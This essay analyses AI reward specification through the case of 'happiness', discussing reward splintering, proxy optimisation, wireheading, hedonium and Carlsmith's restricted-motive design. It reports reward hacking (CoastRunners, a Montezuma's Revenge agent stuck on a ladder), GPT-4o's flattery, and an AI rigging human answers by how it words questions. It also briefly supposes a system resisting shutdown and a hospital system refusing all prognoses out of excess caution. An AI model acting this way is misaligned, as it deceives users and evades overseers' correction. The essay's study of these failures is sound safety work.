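Strong arms and a strong grip usually go together, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander uses this pattern to explain why surveys disagree about which countries are happiest. Scandinavian countries come top when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people find their lives.

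Alexander still treats happiness as a meaningful idea. Everyone agrees that a millionaire who spends his days surfing and playing with his children is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child who learns the word from such cases never has to decide whether it refers to positive emotion or to satisfaction with life, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts without noticing. Alexander's imaginary Mr Red gives Finland a happiness score of 5 and Costa Rica 4, while his Ms Green gives Costa Rica 5 and Finland 4.5. Both think Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they might agree on 99.9 per cent of the questions anyone ever asked them.

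A statistician could try to settle the matter by computing the single measure that captures most of the variation in all the surveys. A commenter on the essay replied that this would summarise the data well but couldn't show whether emotion or satisfaction matters more to happiness.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated, because people with the most meaningful lives are constantly fighting adversity. That seems too strong, since many people find both in the same job or family. But if the objection is even partly right, the signs of happiness diverge sooner than Alexander supposes.

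Alexander came to doubt that separating tails were the right image for moral theories. The man with the strongest arm still has a pretty good grip, but a universe of nervous tissue in constant euphoria, which a utilitarian might recommend, is abominable from a religious point of view, not second-best. He prefers the image of a railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Every line follows the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so passengers needn't care which train they are on. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

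The ministry's housing programme falls where different accounts of happiness agree. It would make people feel better, raise their satisfaction and improve their lives by almost anyone's standards. The implant is far past the point where those accounts diverge. Alexander adds that this is a problem for people like him, who think morality depends on what people mean by it. A hedonist who believes that the goodness of pleasure is simply a fact won't mind where maximising it leads.

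### When a reward splinters

In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford, treats happiness as a label for a bundle of correlated features, including a sense of wellbeing, smiles, certain brain chemicals and saying "I am happy" in surveys. Other features, such as continuous experience and identity, are so universal that nobody thinks to list them. All of these features can separate from one another. A person with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling. A person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, may feel happy without the usual continuity, and a simple program can print "I am happy" for ever.

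Someone who only wants to describe the world can classify these cases in whatever way is convenient. Armstrong would extend "happiness" to the person with amnesia and use another term for the program. The decision matters much more once a machine has happiness as its goal. If the designers decide that people with amnesia don't have "true happiness", the machine can freely sacrifice those people's happiness to its other goals.

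Armstrong's main example is an AI whose users click to report whether they were happy or disappointed with an interaction. It receives a reward of 1 for a happy click and 0 for a disappointed one. Later it learns to detect smiles, which match the happy clicks almost perfectly in its training data. The reward could now stand for the click, the smile or some mixture. The difference starts to matter when the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. Armstrong calls this reward splintering, where several possible rewards fit the training data but lead to very different results in the wider world.

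A powerful system can also separate these features itself. Smiles and clicks go together because both depend on how a person feels, and a machine that controls either one directly removes that connection. Armstrong imagines an AI whose job is to enforce the law. During training the law is fixed, but if the AI becomes able to change it, the easiest law to enforce is one that forbids nothing. He thinks a system should be especially cautious about features that its own choices can alter.

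In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a toy version. An AI learned from pictures of people, with "happy" written on the smiling ones and "sad" on the unsmiling ones. Its reward depended on the label. Once it could change the text, it could produce unsmiling faces marked "happy".

A commercial product had a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People approve of answers that take their side as well as answers that help them.

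Optimising for approval was only part of the cause of that failure, because OpenAI had combined the ratings with other rewards. The failure was also a long way from wireheading. Nobody stimulated anyone's brain, users could close the window, and there is little reason to think the flattery made them unusually happy. The company and its critics also agreed that the update was a mistake, whereas people disagree about Oscar.

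People often revise a concept when features that used to occur together stop doing so. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean extending a concept to a new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They write that before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain accompanied it. A police AI that learned this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Once surgeons could stop and restart a heart, people redefined death as brain death, and they would have to redefine it again if anyone learned to rebuild a dead brain.

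Some concepts have one obvious successor, but others have several. Armstrong's example of the latter is temperature, which became both a quantity in physics and the subject of research on how heat feels. Happiness may be another, since pleasure and a life worth living are both plausible successors to the everyday idea. Armstrong strongly believes, though he admits he hasn't proved it, that a machine with a good model of the world could work out that its training videos of happy people were about actual people, and so wouldn't fill the universe with videos. Even if he is right, the machine would have to choose between housing people and wireheading them, because both affect actual people.

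### What happens to everything the target leaves out

A high score on one feature doesn't guarantee high scores on the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, contains the stronger result that, under certain conditions, a maximiser drives everything its target omits to the lowest possible level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by L attributes that people care about, such as pleasure, friendship and freedom. The machine's proxy depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They assume that:

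- people always prefer more of each attribute, if the others stay the same;
- the proxy is continuous and always rises with each attribute it mentions;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so a little less of one makes room for a little more of another;
- each attribute *k* has a minimum level, b*ₖ*;
- as the machine improves the proxy, the world settles at some final state.

In that final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If the proxy omits friendship, for example, and friendship is still above its minimum, the machine could reduce friendship slightly and use the freed resources to increase pleasure. That would raise the proxy, so the world can't yet have reached its final state.

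For example, suppose the ministry divides 25 units of resources between pleasure, *p*, and company, *c*. The true value is √p + √c, so each extra unit of either one adds less than the unit before. The instruction covers only pleasure.

| Pleasure (the proxy) | Company | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 16 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 9 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 5.0 |

At first the officials are right to be delighted, because people start with plenty of company and very little pleasure. The true value peaks when company and pleasure are equal, then falls below its starting point, while the proxy rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, whatever minimum acceptable value someone sets, the result will be worse if an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

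The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about resources. If Pearce's genetic changes raised people's mood without using up anything that friendship needs, friendship wouldn't have to decline. But Oscar's implant takes up nearly all his waking hours. The theorem also assumes that people value the omitted attributes for more than the pleasure in them. A strict hedonist would reply that an instruction to maximise pleasure omits nothing of value.

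### When a step towards happiness earns the reward

A target can include the right goal and still fail if it also gives credit for steps towards that goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish a state's reward, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which includes what is likely to follow. They show that mixing even a little value into the reward can be disastrous.

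The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds at each step with a small probability, ε. It then enters an instrumental state, which is slightly unpleasant, with a reward of −1. From there it can move to the goal, which has a large reward, M, before returning to the common state. The agent does best if it always keeps moving.

Take M = 100 and ε = 1/98. A full round lasts 100 steps on average, with 98 in the common state and one in each of the others. The average reward is therefore (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designers make one mistake and give the instrumental state a reward of 5, because good things usually follow it. A full round now earns 105, or 1.05 per step, but an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent will therefore stay there for ever, earning a true reward of −1 per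 step, the worst possible average.

A system that learns from people's choices can easily pick up this kind of mistake. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common learning method shows people pairs of short sequences of behaviour and assumes they judge each sequence only by the rewards within it. But people also think about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with enough data the method learns each state's value, plus a constant, instead of its reward.

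A medical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exposure therapy might ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, and later for much longer. A system that learned from therapists' transcripts would probably assign reward to that first minute. A cured patient no longer needs the system, so it gets no further reward from him. It could therefore get the most reward by having the same patient resist for one minute, over and over, without ever curing him.

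The ministry could make the same mistake with relief. Yudkowsky takes ibuprofen partly so that he can finish his article. A system that observed thousands of such choices and treated relief as the only reason for them might give people permanent relief in a form that left them unable to write.

This is a warning about a mechanism and doesn't show how common it is. The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the best states are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. Some evidence comes from video games. In an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward had to cross a ladder to collect a key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

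### Three readings of happiness and three options

Suppose the officials refuse to choose a single meaning of "happy". They give the system three readings: pleasure, satisfaction with life, and a life that people judge to be good. The system scores a depression clinic, a mood drug and the electrode on each reading. It then needs a rule for combining the scores, and the table shows three candidates.

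| Option | Pleasure | Satisfaction | Life judged good | Plain average | Worst score | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 0.62 |
| Mood drug | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | **0.67** |
| Electrode | 100 | 0 | −50 | **16.7** | −50 | 0.33 |

For the last column, the system rescales the scores on each reading so that the lowest option gets 0, the highest gets 1, and the remaining option falls proportionally between them. The drug's 9 for pleasure becomes (9 − 6)/(100 − 6), or about 0.03, which is so low because the electrode scores 100.

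Each rule ranks a different option first, and each depends on a judgement about value. The plain average treats one point of pleasure as worth one point of satisfaction. The electrode wins under this rule only because someone gave it 100 for pleasure. If it scored below 71, the drug would win. Under the worst-score rule, a low score on one reading can rule out an option that does brilliantly on the other two. Rescaling gives the gap between the best and worst options equal weight on every reading, whether that gap is between ecstasy and boredom or between two decent lives.

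Rescaling also makes the choice depend on options that nobody wants. Without the electrode, the drug beats the clinic by 0.67 to 0.33. If we then add a posting to a war zone that makes people miserable but that others admire, with scores of −20, −10 and 5, the clinic wins by 0.95 to 0.67. The posting comes last on pleasure and satisfaction and ties for last on the third reading, but including it shrinks the drug's rescaled lead in pleasure and satisfaction.

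*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* also describes setting a minimum for one objective and maximising another. If the ministry requires at least 5 for a life judged good and then maximises pleasure, it gets the drug. If it requires 5.5, it gets the clinic. Both minimums rule out the electrode, but only because an official decided that no amount of pleasure could make up for a bad enough life. A hedonist would reject that decision, along with the two readings that don't measure pleasure.

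### An alarm for splintering

Even without a good rule for choosing, a system might notice that its readings of happiness have begun to conflict. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes a measure for this:

Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r)

Here *r* is one reading of the reward, f(r) is its weight, and m(r) is the highest expected score the system could achieve if it maximised that reading alone. The first part is the average of these highest scores across the readings. The second is the highest average score that any single option achieves. If one option is best on every reading, the two parts are equal and the measure is zero. The gap grows as the readings favour different options.

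If each reading has a weight of one third, the clinic and the drug produce almost no conflict. The best scores on the three readings are 9, 7 and 6, which average 7.33. The best average for a single option is the drug's 7, so the measure is 0.33. With the electrode on the list, the best scores are 100, 7 and 6, which average 37.67. The best average for a single option is now the electrode's 16.67, so the measure rises to 21. An alarm set at 5 would go off as soon as the system discovered the electrode.

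However, whether the engineer notices the conflict depends on how the scores are scaled. With the rescaled scores, the measure is 0.33 both with and without the electrode, so the engineer would notice nothing. The raw scores make the conflict obvious because they assign the extra pleasure an enormous value, which is disputable.

The weights matter too. Armstrong bases them on how closely a reading fits the labelled examples and how simple it is:

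f(r) = exp(−d(r,R) − c(r))

The distance, *d*, measures how far the reading departs from the reward *R* on the examples, and *c* measures its complexity. If all three readings fit the examples equally well, the simplest gets the most weight, and pleasure is probably simpler to describe than a good life. With weights of 0.6 for pleasure and 0.2 for each of the others, the electrode's average rises from 16.7 to 50. Simplicity is a poor reason to think that pleasure matters three times as much as either of the others, even though it is often a sensible guide to which explanation is true.

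The alarm also can't detect a conflict with a reading that isn't on the list. If all the system's readings were smiles, happy clicks and brain chemistry, an electrode might raise them all together. The measure would then be close to zero, and the engineer would take that as a good sign.

### The price of caution

One of Armstrong's suggestions is that the system become conservative about its reward when the alarm goes off. The worst-score rule is the simplest way to do this, and it easily rejects the electrode. It does less well when choosing between the clinic and the drug. The drug scores three points higher on pleasure and one point higher on satisfaction, but the rule rejects it because it scores one point lower on the remaining reading. A health service that followed this rule would turn down many treatments its patients would be glad to have.

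Adding readings makes the problem worse. Suppose one official thinks happiness is worthless unless people have earned it, and scores the clinic at −10 and an empty building at 0. The worst-score rule now favours the empty building, even though every other official wants the clinic.

Armstrong therefore mentions "smooth minimums", which give low scores extra weight without always letting the lowest decide. One common formula is

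score = −(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−kx))

where *x* is the option's score on each reading and a larger *k* means more caution. When *k* is 0.5, the drug scores 6.4, the clinic 6 and the electrode −47.8, so the system can offer the drug and still refuse the electrode. When *k* is 1, the drug falls just below 6 and the clinic wins again. This seems much better than the strict worst-score rule, because a small loss on one reading no longer outweighs every gain on the others.

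But somebody still has to choose *k*. Armstrong would start with too much caution and let the system learn from people how much they want. He adds that a model of human caution will probably underestimate how much the system needs. People learned caution from risks that one person or one government could cause, and their habits may be too relaxed for a machine that can change everyone's brain in a year.

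A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested weighing mixed cases more as people do. A plan might match a desirable pattern by 84 per cent and an undesirable one by 52 per cent. A cautious system would give the bad match extra weight, and could reject the plan even though the good match was stronger. This would work for Oscar if the system had learned that his helplessness was a bad sign, but not if it had learned only about pleasure.

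### Asking people, and steering the answer

Armstrong also suggests that the system ask questions. It should choose ones that distinguish between readings that fit the examples well but that it can't maximise together. A question about Oscar would be very useful, but another about the clinic wouldn't help, because the clinic scores 6 on all three readings.

But the system has to word the question. It could ask, "Should we take away the best feeling this man has ever had?" or "Should we leave this man in bed with a wire in his head until he dies?" Many officials would answer no to both. If the system can predict this, it can choose the answer by choosing the question. Armstrong says it is then close to rigging its own learning process and getting people "to sign off on it". Hibbard's plan to train a machine on human agreement has the same weakness.

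Armstrong proposes showing the system questions that people have labelled manipulative or honest, so that it can prefer the honest ones. It could also suggest new questions and ask people whether those are manipulative. This should catch crude tricks. However, asking whether a question is manipulative also involves choosing words, and a sufficiently capable system could eventually get people to give either answer using questions that passed every test for manipulation. Armstrong concludes that people have nothing left to teach the system at that point. It would have to extend their values by its own judgement, much as coherent extrapolated volition would.

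The commenter who wrote about mixed cases suggested that, until then, the part of the system that chooses the questions could have different goals from the part that acts on the answers, so that it gains nothing by steering those answers. That would remove a motive for manipulation, but even an honest pollster has to choose some wording. The ministry could therefore ask each question in several ways and treat a change in the answer as a sign that people have no settled view. In Oscar's case, "no settled view" may be the most accurate result the ministry can get.

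### Staying away from disputed cases

If people have no settled view of a situation, a system can try not to create it. Armstrong has also suggested that an AI should, by default, avoid ambiguous situations that are far from anything people know. The ministry's system would open the clinic and build the houses, but it would not use the electrode until people had made up their minds about it.

A commenter on Alexander's essay reached much the same conclusion about human morality. The commenter wrote that if your theory tells you to put the world's population on drugs, you shouldn't do it, and should keep to actions that several moral theories support. Another commenter agreed that this was a very good rule for anyone without the power to do such things, which means everyone now alive. The difficulty comes with a being that has that power, since it can't treat the extreme options as idle speculation.

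The rule still seems a good one for the ministry's system, because the ministry can withhold implants this year and still offer them next year, but it can't give back twenty years to people who come to regret them. After twenty years with an implant, people may be unable to regret anything. A hedonist would object that every year without implants wastes an enormous amount of happiness, and she would be right if her view of value is correct. But while that question is open, the ministry has a strong reason to wait.

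A system should avoid a situation only if it is both unfamiliar and ambiguous. In 1840, operating on an unconscious patient would have been far outside most surgeons' experience, but few people would have thought a painless amputation worse than a painful one. A system that avoided everything unfamiliar would have refused anaesthetics. But to apply both parts of the test, a system must recognise ambiguity, so it still needs something like Armstrong's alarm, with the same weaknesses.

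It also can't avoid a situation that already exists. Ruth has had her implant for years and approves of it every morning. Switching it off against her will would be at least as controversial as leaving it on, and the system has to do one or the other.

### Not building the maximiser

Caution, questions and avoidance all restrain a system that is still trying to maximise happiness. Some researchers would instead limit how hard the system optimises when its objective may be wrong, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers on this approach. In the earlier example, a system that stopped at 9 or 16 units of pleasure would have done people a lot of good. But the proxy rose steadily throughout, so the system couldn't have told from the proxy where to stop.

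The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues against building such maximisers. He accepts that if a powerful system optimises the long-term future very hard for slightly wrong values, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He concludes that developers should build systems that follow instructions safely and won't seize power or resist being shut down, rather than try to get the values exactly right.

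The proposal relies on motives that concern actions more than outcomes. A system designed to minimise lying might tell one lie now to prevent five later. Carlsmith wants a system that rejects any action that is a lie, even when refusing will lead it to lie five times later. Similarly, it would check whether each action follows the instructions, rather than try to maximise the amount of instruction-following in the world.

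Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate small errors much better than a goal can. He compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most catlike image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats well, because most photographs aren't close to the concept's boundary. Producing the most catlike image pushes the concept to its limit, where the oddity is likely to dominate the result.

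Suppose a hospital's system only judges whether each treatment that doctors propose would make the patient happier. If its concept of happiness gives too much weight to pleasure, it will misjudge cases like Oscar's, but doctors will seldom describe one. A system with the same concept and an instruction to maximise happiness would search for cases like his, so the same error would do far more harm.

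Carlsmith calls this an intuition and asks for more rigorous arguments on both sides. He also doubts that anyone has shown exactly when slightly wrong values lead to disaster. The usual reasoning seems to imply that if two people had slightly different values, either one, given enough power, would create a world the other found worthless. Some people will find that implausible, and he thinks those who accept it should start worrying about people as well.

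He accepts several objections to his own proposal. One is that people will want AI systems to pursue distant results. The ministry wants each prescription to be sensible, but it also wants less depression in ten years' time. Once it asks for that, the system has a goal that its restrictions make harder to reach.

The system may then find the nearest option that the restrictions allow, which AI researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. This happened when the officials banned electrodes and the system turned to drugs and genes. Carlsmith agrees that a list of forbidden acts won't be enough when a system has very many ways to reach its goal. He puts some of his hope in limiting the system's options in the first place, so that its motives don't have to rule out every route.

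The restrictions also need the right weight. The system will break restrictions that are too weak when the expected gain is large enough, but if they are absolute, it may put avoiding even a tiny chance of breaking one ahead of everything else. For example, a hospital system with an absolute rule against deceiving patients might refuse to give any prognosis, because every prognosis could turn out to mislead. Carlsmith therefore prefers strong but finite weights, and accepts that too much weight would make a system too cautious to be useful.

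A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a deeper doubt. The reader expects training to produce systems that mainly pursue results, with restrictions added on top, and expects those systems to find ways around the restrictions as they get smarter, because nothing in their main motive supports them. Carlsmith answers that current systems already follow instructions fairly well in new situations, and that systems of intermediate ability might do the same for long enough to help researchers find something better. He doesn't think this would be good enough for a superintelligence, and he calls relying on one with alien motives extremely scary.

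His proposal still has a clear advantage over the ministry's original plan. If an official asks such a system to reduce depression, a flaw in its idea of happiness is less likely to determine what happens to the whole country. But if officials decide that Oscar is happy and tell the system to offer everyone an implant, it will do that too.

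## How to check an argument that relies on the word "happiness"

A short argument may persuade the officials that Oscar is happy. Someone on the committee offers two or three premises about happiness, the others agree with each one, and the committee concludes that it should recommend the implant. Such an argument can fail even though every premise sounds true, because people test the premises against ordinary happy people and then apply the conclusion to a wirehead.

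The same thing can happen with the word "parent", as in this argument: parents love their children; a sperm donor is a parent of every child born from his donations; therefore he loves them all, though he has never met one. People accept the first claim because they are thinking of adults who bring children up, but in that sense the donor isn't a parent. They accept the second because they are thinking of genetics, and in that sense some parents don't love their children. Most parents fit both descriptions, so people rarely notice the difference. Philosophers call the mistake of switching between two meanings of a word equivocation.

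### A checking procedure

To check an argument about happiness for the same mistake:

1. Write out every premise, including any that the speaker left unsaid.
2. Replace "happiness" with one stated meaning, and use that meaning throughout.
3. Ask whether each premise is still true of the boundary case.
4. Repeat this with the other meanings.
5. Keep only the conclusions that survive.

The conclusion that remains after this check is often weaker than the original, or needs an extra premise that the speaker never defended. The committee can use the procedure to identify the premise it needs to debate, but not to determine whether that premise is true.

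### Does everyone have a reason to wirehead?

Suppose an official argues as follows:

1. Everyone wants happiness.
2. Wireheads are the happiest people there could be.
3. Therefore everyone has a reason to become a wirehead.

The claim that everyone wants happiness is very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that everyone agrees the highest good is *eudaimonia*, a Greek word usually translated as "happiness". But he added that people disagree about what it consists of, so they agreed mainly on the name.

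| Meaning of "happiness" | Does everyone want it? | Does Oscar have the most of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure without pain | Yes, but most people want other things too | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life | Most people do | No, he can't form a view of his life |
| Doing better than expected | Probably | No, unless something keeps his expectations low |
| A good life | Yes, almost by definition | People disagree |

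Only the first meaning makes both premises true without further argument. With that meaning, the argument shows that everyone has *some* reason to become a wirehead, namely the pleasure. This is a modest result, because other reasons can outweigh it. A father who would enjoy the implant may have a much stronger reason to refuse it so that he can look after his children.

To show that people ought to accept the implant, the official would have to add that nothing except pleasure gives anyone a reason to act. A hedonist may believe something close to that, but the claim that everyone wants happiness doesn't support it. If the official switches to the last meaning, a good life, almost everyone will agree that they want it, but he can't then point to Oscar's pleasure as proof that Oscar has it.

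### Would a happiness maximiser be safe?

Another official is sure that Oscar isn't really happy, and finds this reassuring. Her argument has two steps that she would probably leave unsaid:

1. Wireheading is not real happiness.
2. A system told to maximise happiness will produce only real happiness. (*unsaid*)
3. Therefore the system will not wirehead anyone.
4. A system that doesn't wirehead anyone is safe. (*unsaid*)
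5. Therefore a happiness maximiser is safe.

If "happiness" means pleasure, her opening premise is false, because Oscar has plenty of it. If it means a good life, the premise is true for anyone who thinks Oscar's life is a bad one. But then the system will produce only real happiness if its target has that meaning too, which depends on what its builders wrote or what it learned from their examples. Otherwise, the system can produce something that meets its target but isn't real happiness.

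If engineers manage to build a system that takes people's protests as evidence about its goal, as Loosemore hopes, the step from the instruction to real happiness would become more reliable because of their work, not because of the official's view of what counts as real happiness.

The claim about safety fails even if the system understands a good life perfectly. It might force families to move to towns where they would flourish, or resist being switched off because nobody else would look after people so well. It is still true that a system which reliably aims at good lives will not deliberately produce bad ones, but the whole difficulty is in making it aim at them reliably.

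"Wireheading" can also change its meaning in this argument. In *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, Everitt and Hutter use the word for an AI system that takes a shortcut to its own reward sensor. They propose a system that treats the reward signal as information for learning a utility function, which ranks outcomes. A system that never touched its own sensor could still put electrodes in everyone's brain, if the utility function it had learned gave pleasure a high enough value. An official who read only the title might miss this and think that the proposal deals with Oscar.

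### Is hedonium the best use of the universe?

The most ambitious argument of this kind concerns hedonium, the pleasure-producing matter with which a hedonistic AI might fill the universe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, who also named its opposite, "dolorium", which produces as much pain as possible. The argument runs:

1. Happy lives are good.
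2. The more happiness the universe contains, the better it is.
3. Hedonium produces more happiness than anything else that could be made from the same matter.
4. Therefore it would be best to fill the universe with hedonium.

When people agree that happy lives are good, they are thinking of lives that include childhoods, friends and everyday activities. Hedonium would have little of this. Bostrom describes how an AI might get more pleasure from its resources. It might simulate only a mind's reward circuitry and leave out memory, the senses and language. It might also replace frequently repeated calculations with a table of stored answers, or make many minds share most of their machinery.

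Hedonium might feel pleasure, but it lacks even the past that Oscar has, and few people would call it a life. So if the argument is about happy lives, it is doubtful that hedonium contains any. If the argument is about pleasure, its opening premise has to become "pleasure is good wherever it occurs, even outside anything we would call a life", and many people who accepted the original premise would reject that.

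A committed hedonist can accept the revised premise without equivocating. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette gives a reason to accept it in *Precis of The Feeling of Value*. She imagines a scientist who lists every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". If Rawlette is right, goodness is part of what pleasure feels like, and a very simple mind that felt pleasure would have something good.

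Carlsmith disputes this route to hedonism in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. He grants that people are unusually sure that pleasure is good, but doubts that this conviction comes from a more trustworthy source than other moral convictions do. He also says he has written against people who denigrate hedonium. So someone can reject Rawlette's theory and still think hedonium has some value, but the argument works only if hedonium is the *best* use of the universe.

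Hedonism about wellbeing doesn't by itself justify creating hedonium. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* starts from the "experience requirement", the idea that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what the being experiences. This concerns what is good *for* a being. A doctor might accept it and devote her career to relieving her patients' pain, yet see no value in creating billions of new minds to enjoy themselves. The argument for hedonium also needs the premise that pleasure adds up across all minds, including minds created to feel it. A hedonist can accept that premise too, and many utilitarians do, but she should state it separately.

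#### A defence

*Hedonium is AI Alignment* argues that readers already want hedonium without realising it. The essay defines the "valence" of a moment as its preferability. If someone numbered the moments of life by how much they would like to live them again, the moments they preferred would get higher numbers. On this view, the best future is the one with the highest total valence, which might be a universe covered in devices, each simulating an enlightened monk at the peak of bliss.

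The essay attributes people's distaste for this picture to "value conflation", the habit of mistaking a sign of value for the value itself. For example, Jack has to choose between two piles of money that are too far away to see clearly. He picks the bigger pile, but it consists of $1 bills and the smaller one of $100 bills. The essay claims people make the same mistake about variety. Most people prefer five seconds on a beach and five at a waterfall to ten seconds on the beach, even if every second is equally good. According to the essay, they are imagining that the change of scene adds enjoyment, although the example has already fixed the amount.

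This is a good point about double counting, and it applies to anyone who objects that Oscar must be bored. The essay then concludes that a lifetime of staring at a blank wall at maximum valence is preferable to an ordinary American middle-class life.

The meaning of "preferability" changes during the argument. At the start it ranks moments that someone would like to relive, but by the end it ranks whole lives and futures. A reader can think the last page of a novel is the best one without wanting a novel made up of that page repeated three hundred times.

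The essay tries to close this gap by claiming that a complete account of the conscious experiences in a scenario leaves nothing out. It infers that a scenario's value is just the sum of the values of its moments. That doesn't follow even if the claim is true, because a complete account would include the order of the experiences and the fact that they all belonged to the same person, and people can care about both. The story of Jack doesn't help, because everyone knows that Jack wants money, while whether people want only valence is the question in dispute.

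*Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, an essay on the website Qualia Computing, is also sympathetic to hedonium. It asks whether anyone would wish such ecstasy to stop. But it says that, for the foreseeable future, even strict utilitarians must work for degrees of intelligent bliss that still respond to information. This reservation is about timing, so it gives little support to a critic who thinks hedonium is worthless.

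#### A criticism

Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, disputes the claim that hedonium would contain so much happiness, because he doubts that copying a happy state trillions of times also copies the happiness. Suppose a man's sense of identity depends partly on being able to explore the world. In a universe full of hedonium, a copy of him has nowhere to explore because other copies fill all the space. The copy's belief that he could explore is false, and Armstrong questions whether he still has the experience that made the original worth copying. Armstrong thinks a mind needs a rich enough connection with its surroundings for its thoughts to be about anything.

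In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter said that an animal could probably be just as happy with a much simpler mind. Armstrong answered that either hedonium must be more complex than people expect, or happiness doesn't require a sophisticated agent. These are two different meanings of "happiness", and each weakens a different premise. If happiness requires a sophisticated agent, hedonium may not be so efficient. If it doesn't, hedonium could be very efficient, but people could agree that happy human lives are good without being committed to valuing hedonium.

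Another commenter pointed out that someone could fill the universe with wireheaded humans instead, which would produce a great deal of real pleasure in beings with few worthwhile experiences. That seems right, and it suggests that Armstrong's doubts about very simple minds aren't enough to refute the argument. A critic also has to deny that pleasure on its own is worth maximising.

### "Wireheading" has the same fault

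The committee might try to avoid the word "happiness" by asking only whether a plan involves wireheading, but in AI research the answer can depend on what people wanted. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button. The tester is supposed to press it when the AI behaves well, but the AI tricks him into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading.

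Now suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the researchers want him to press the button so that he will go away. When the same software tricks him into pressing it, the AI has done what the researchers wanted. Armstrong concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, and that behavior counts as wireheading only relative to some goal.

The problem can also arise in the human case. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?* describes wireheading as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world. Suppose that Ruth, who chose her implant after years of thought, has only one goal, which is to feel pleasure. The implant achieves that goal, so it is no longer clear that she is a wirehead, even though the implant stimulates her brain directly. A definition that mentions only the stimulation and the activities it replaces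 classifies Ruth the same way whatever her goals are.

A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly argued that taking heroin feels to the addict like getting what he wants, and looks like wireheading only to someone who has judged his values. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts can prefer at other moments not to have heroin. He admitted to a minor addiction to news, and said he had done things he didn't want to do at any point, whether before, during or after. His reply allows an observer to criticise an addiction by the addict's own standards. That applies to the woman who begged others to limit her access to her stimulator, but not to Ruth, who has approved of her implant all along.

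#### The barometers

Armstrong still thought a definition would be useful, and in *Defining AI wireheading* he looks for one with the example of an AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. He counts all of these as wireheading:

- rewriting its internal reward counter, or altering the wire that feeds it
- threatening the people who decide the reward
- making the world's barometers show high pressure
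- building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air

On Armstrong's account, an AI wireheads when it takes control of a narrow measurement channel instead of changing the thing being measured. A barometer is a narrow channel because it is tiny compared with the atmosphere. An AI that raised air pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would cause a disaster, but Armstrong doesn't think this is wireheading, because the pressure really would rise everywhere.

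If the domes grow and merge, they eventually form a single dome around the Earth, and pumping air into that dome is no longer wireheading. Nobody can say exactly where the change happens, because there is ordinary vagueness about what counts as "narrow". This differs from the problem with the inspector, where people could agree on every measurement and still give opposite answers because they wanted different things.

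Writers also disagree about whether some real systems are wireheading. In the video game *CoastRunners*, an AI was supposed to finish a boat race but earned points for hitting targets, so it went round in circles hitting the same ones. The Next Web (2021) and Armstrong agree about what the boat did, but The Next Web presents it as wireheading and compares it with addiction. Armstrong thinks it probably isn't, because hitting targets is much of what the game asks players to do. He says the same trick in *SimCity*, where the score stands for the running of a whole city, would look more like wireheading.

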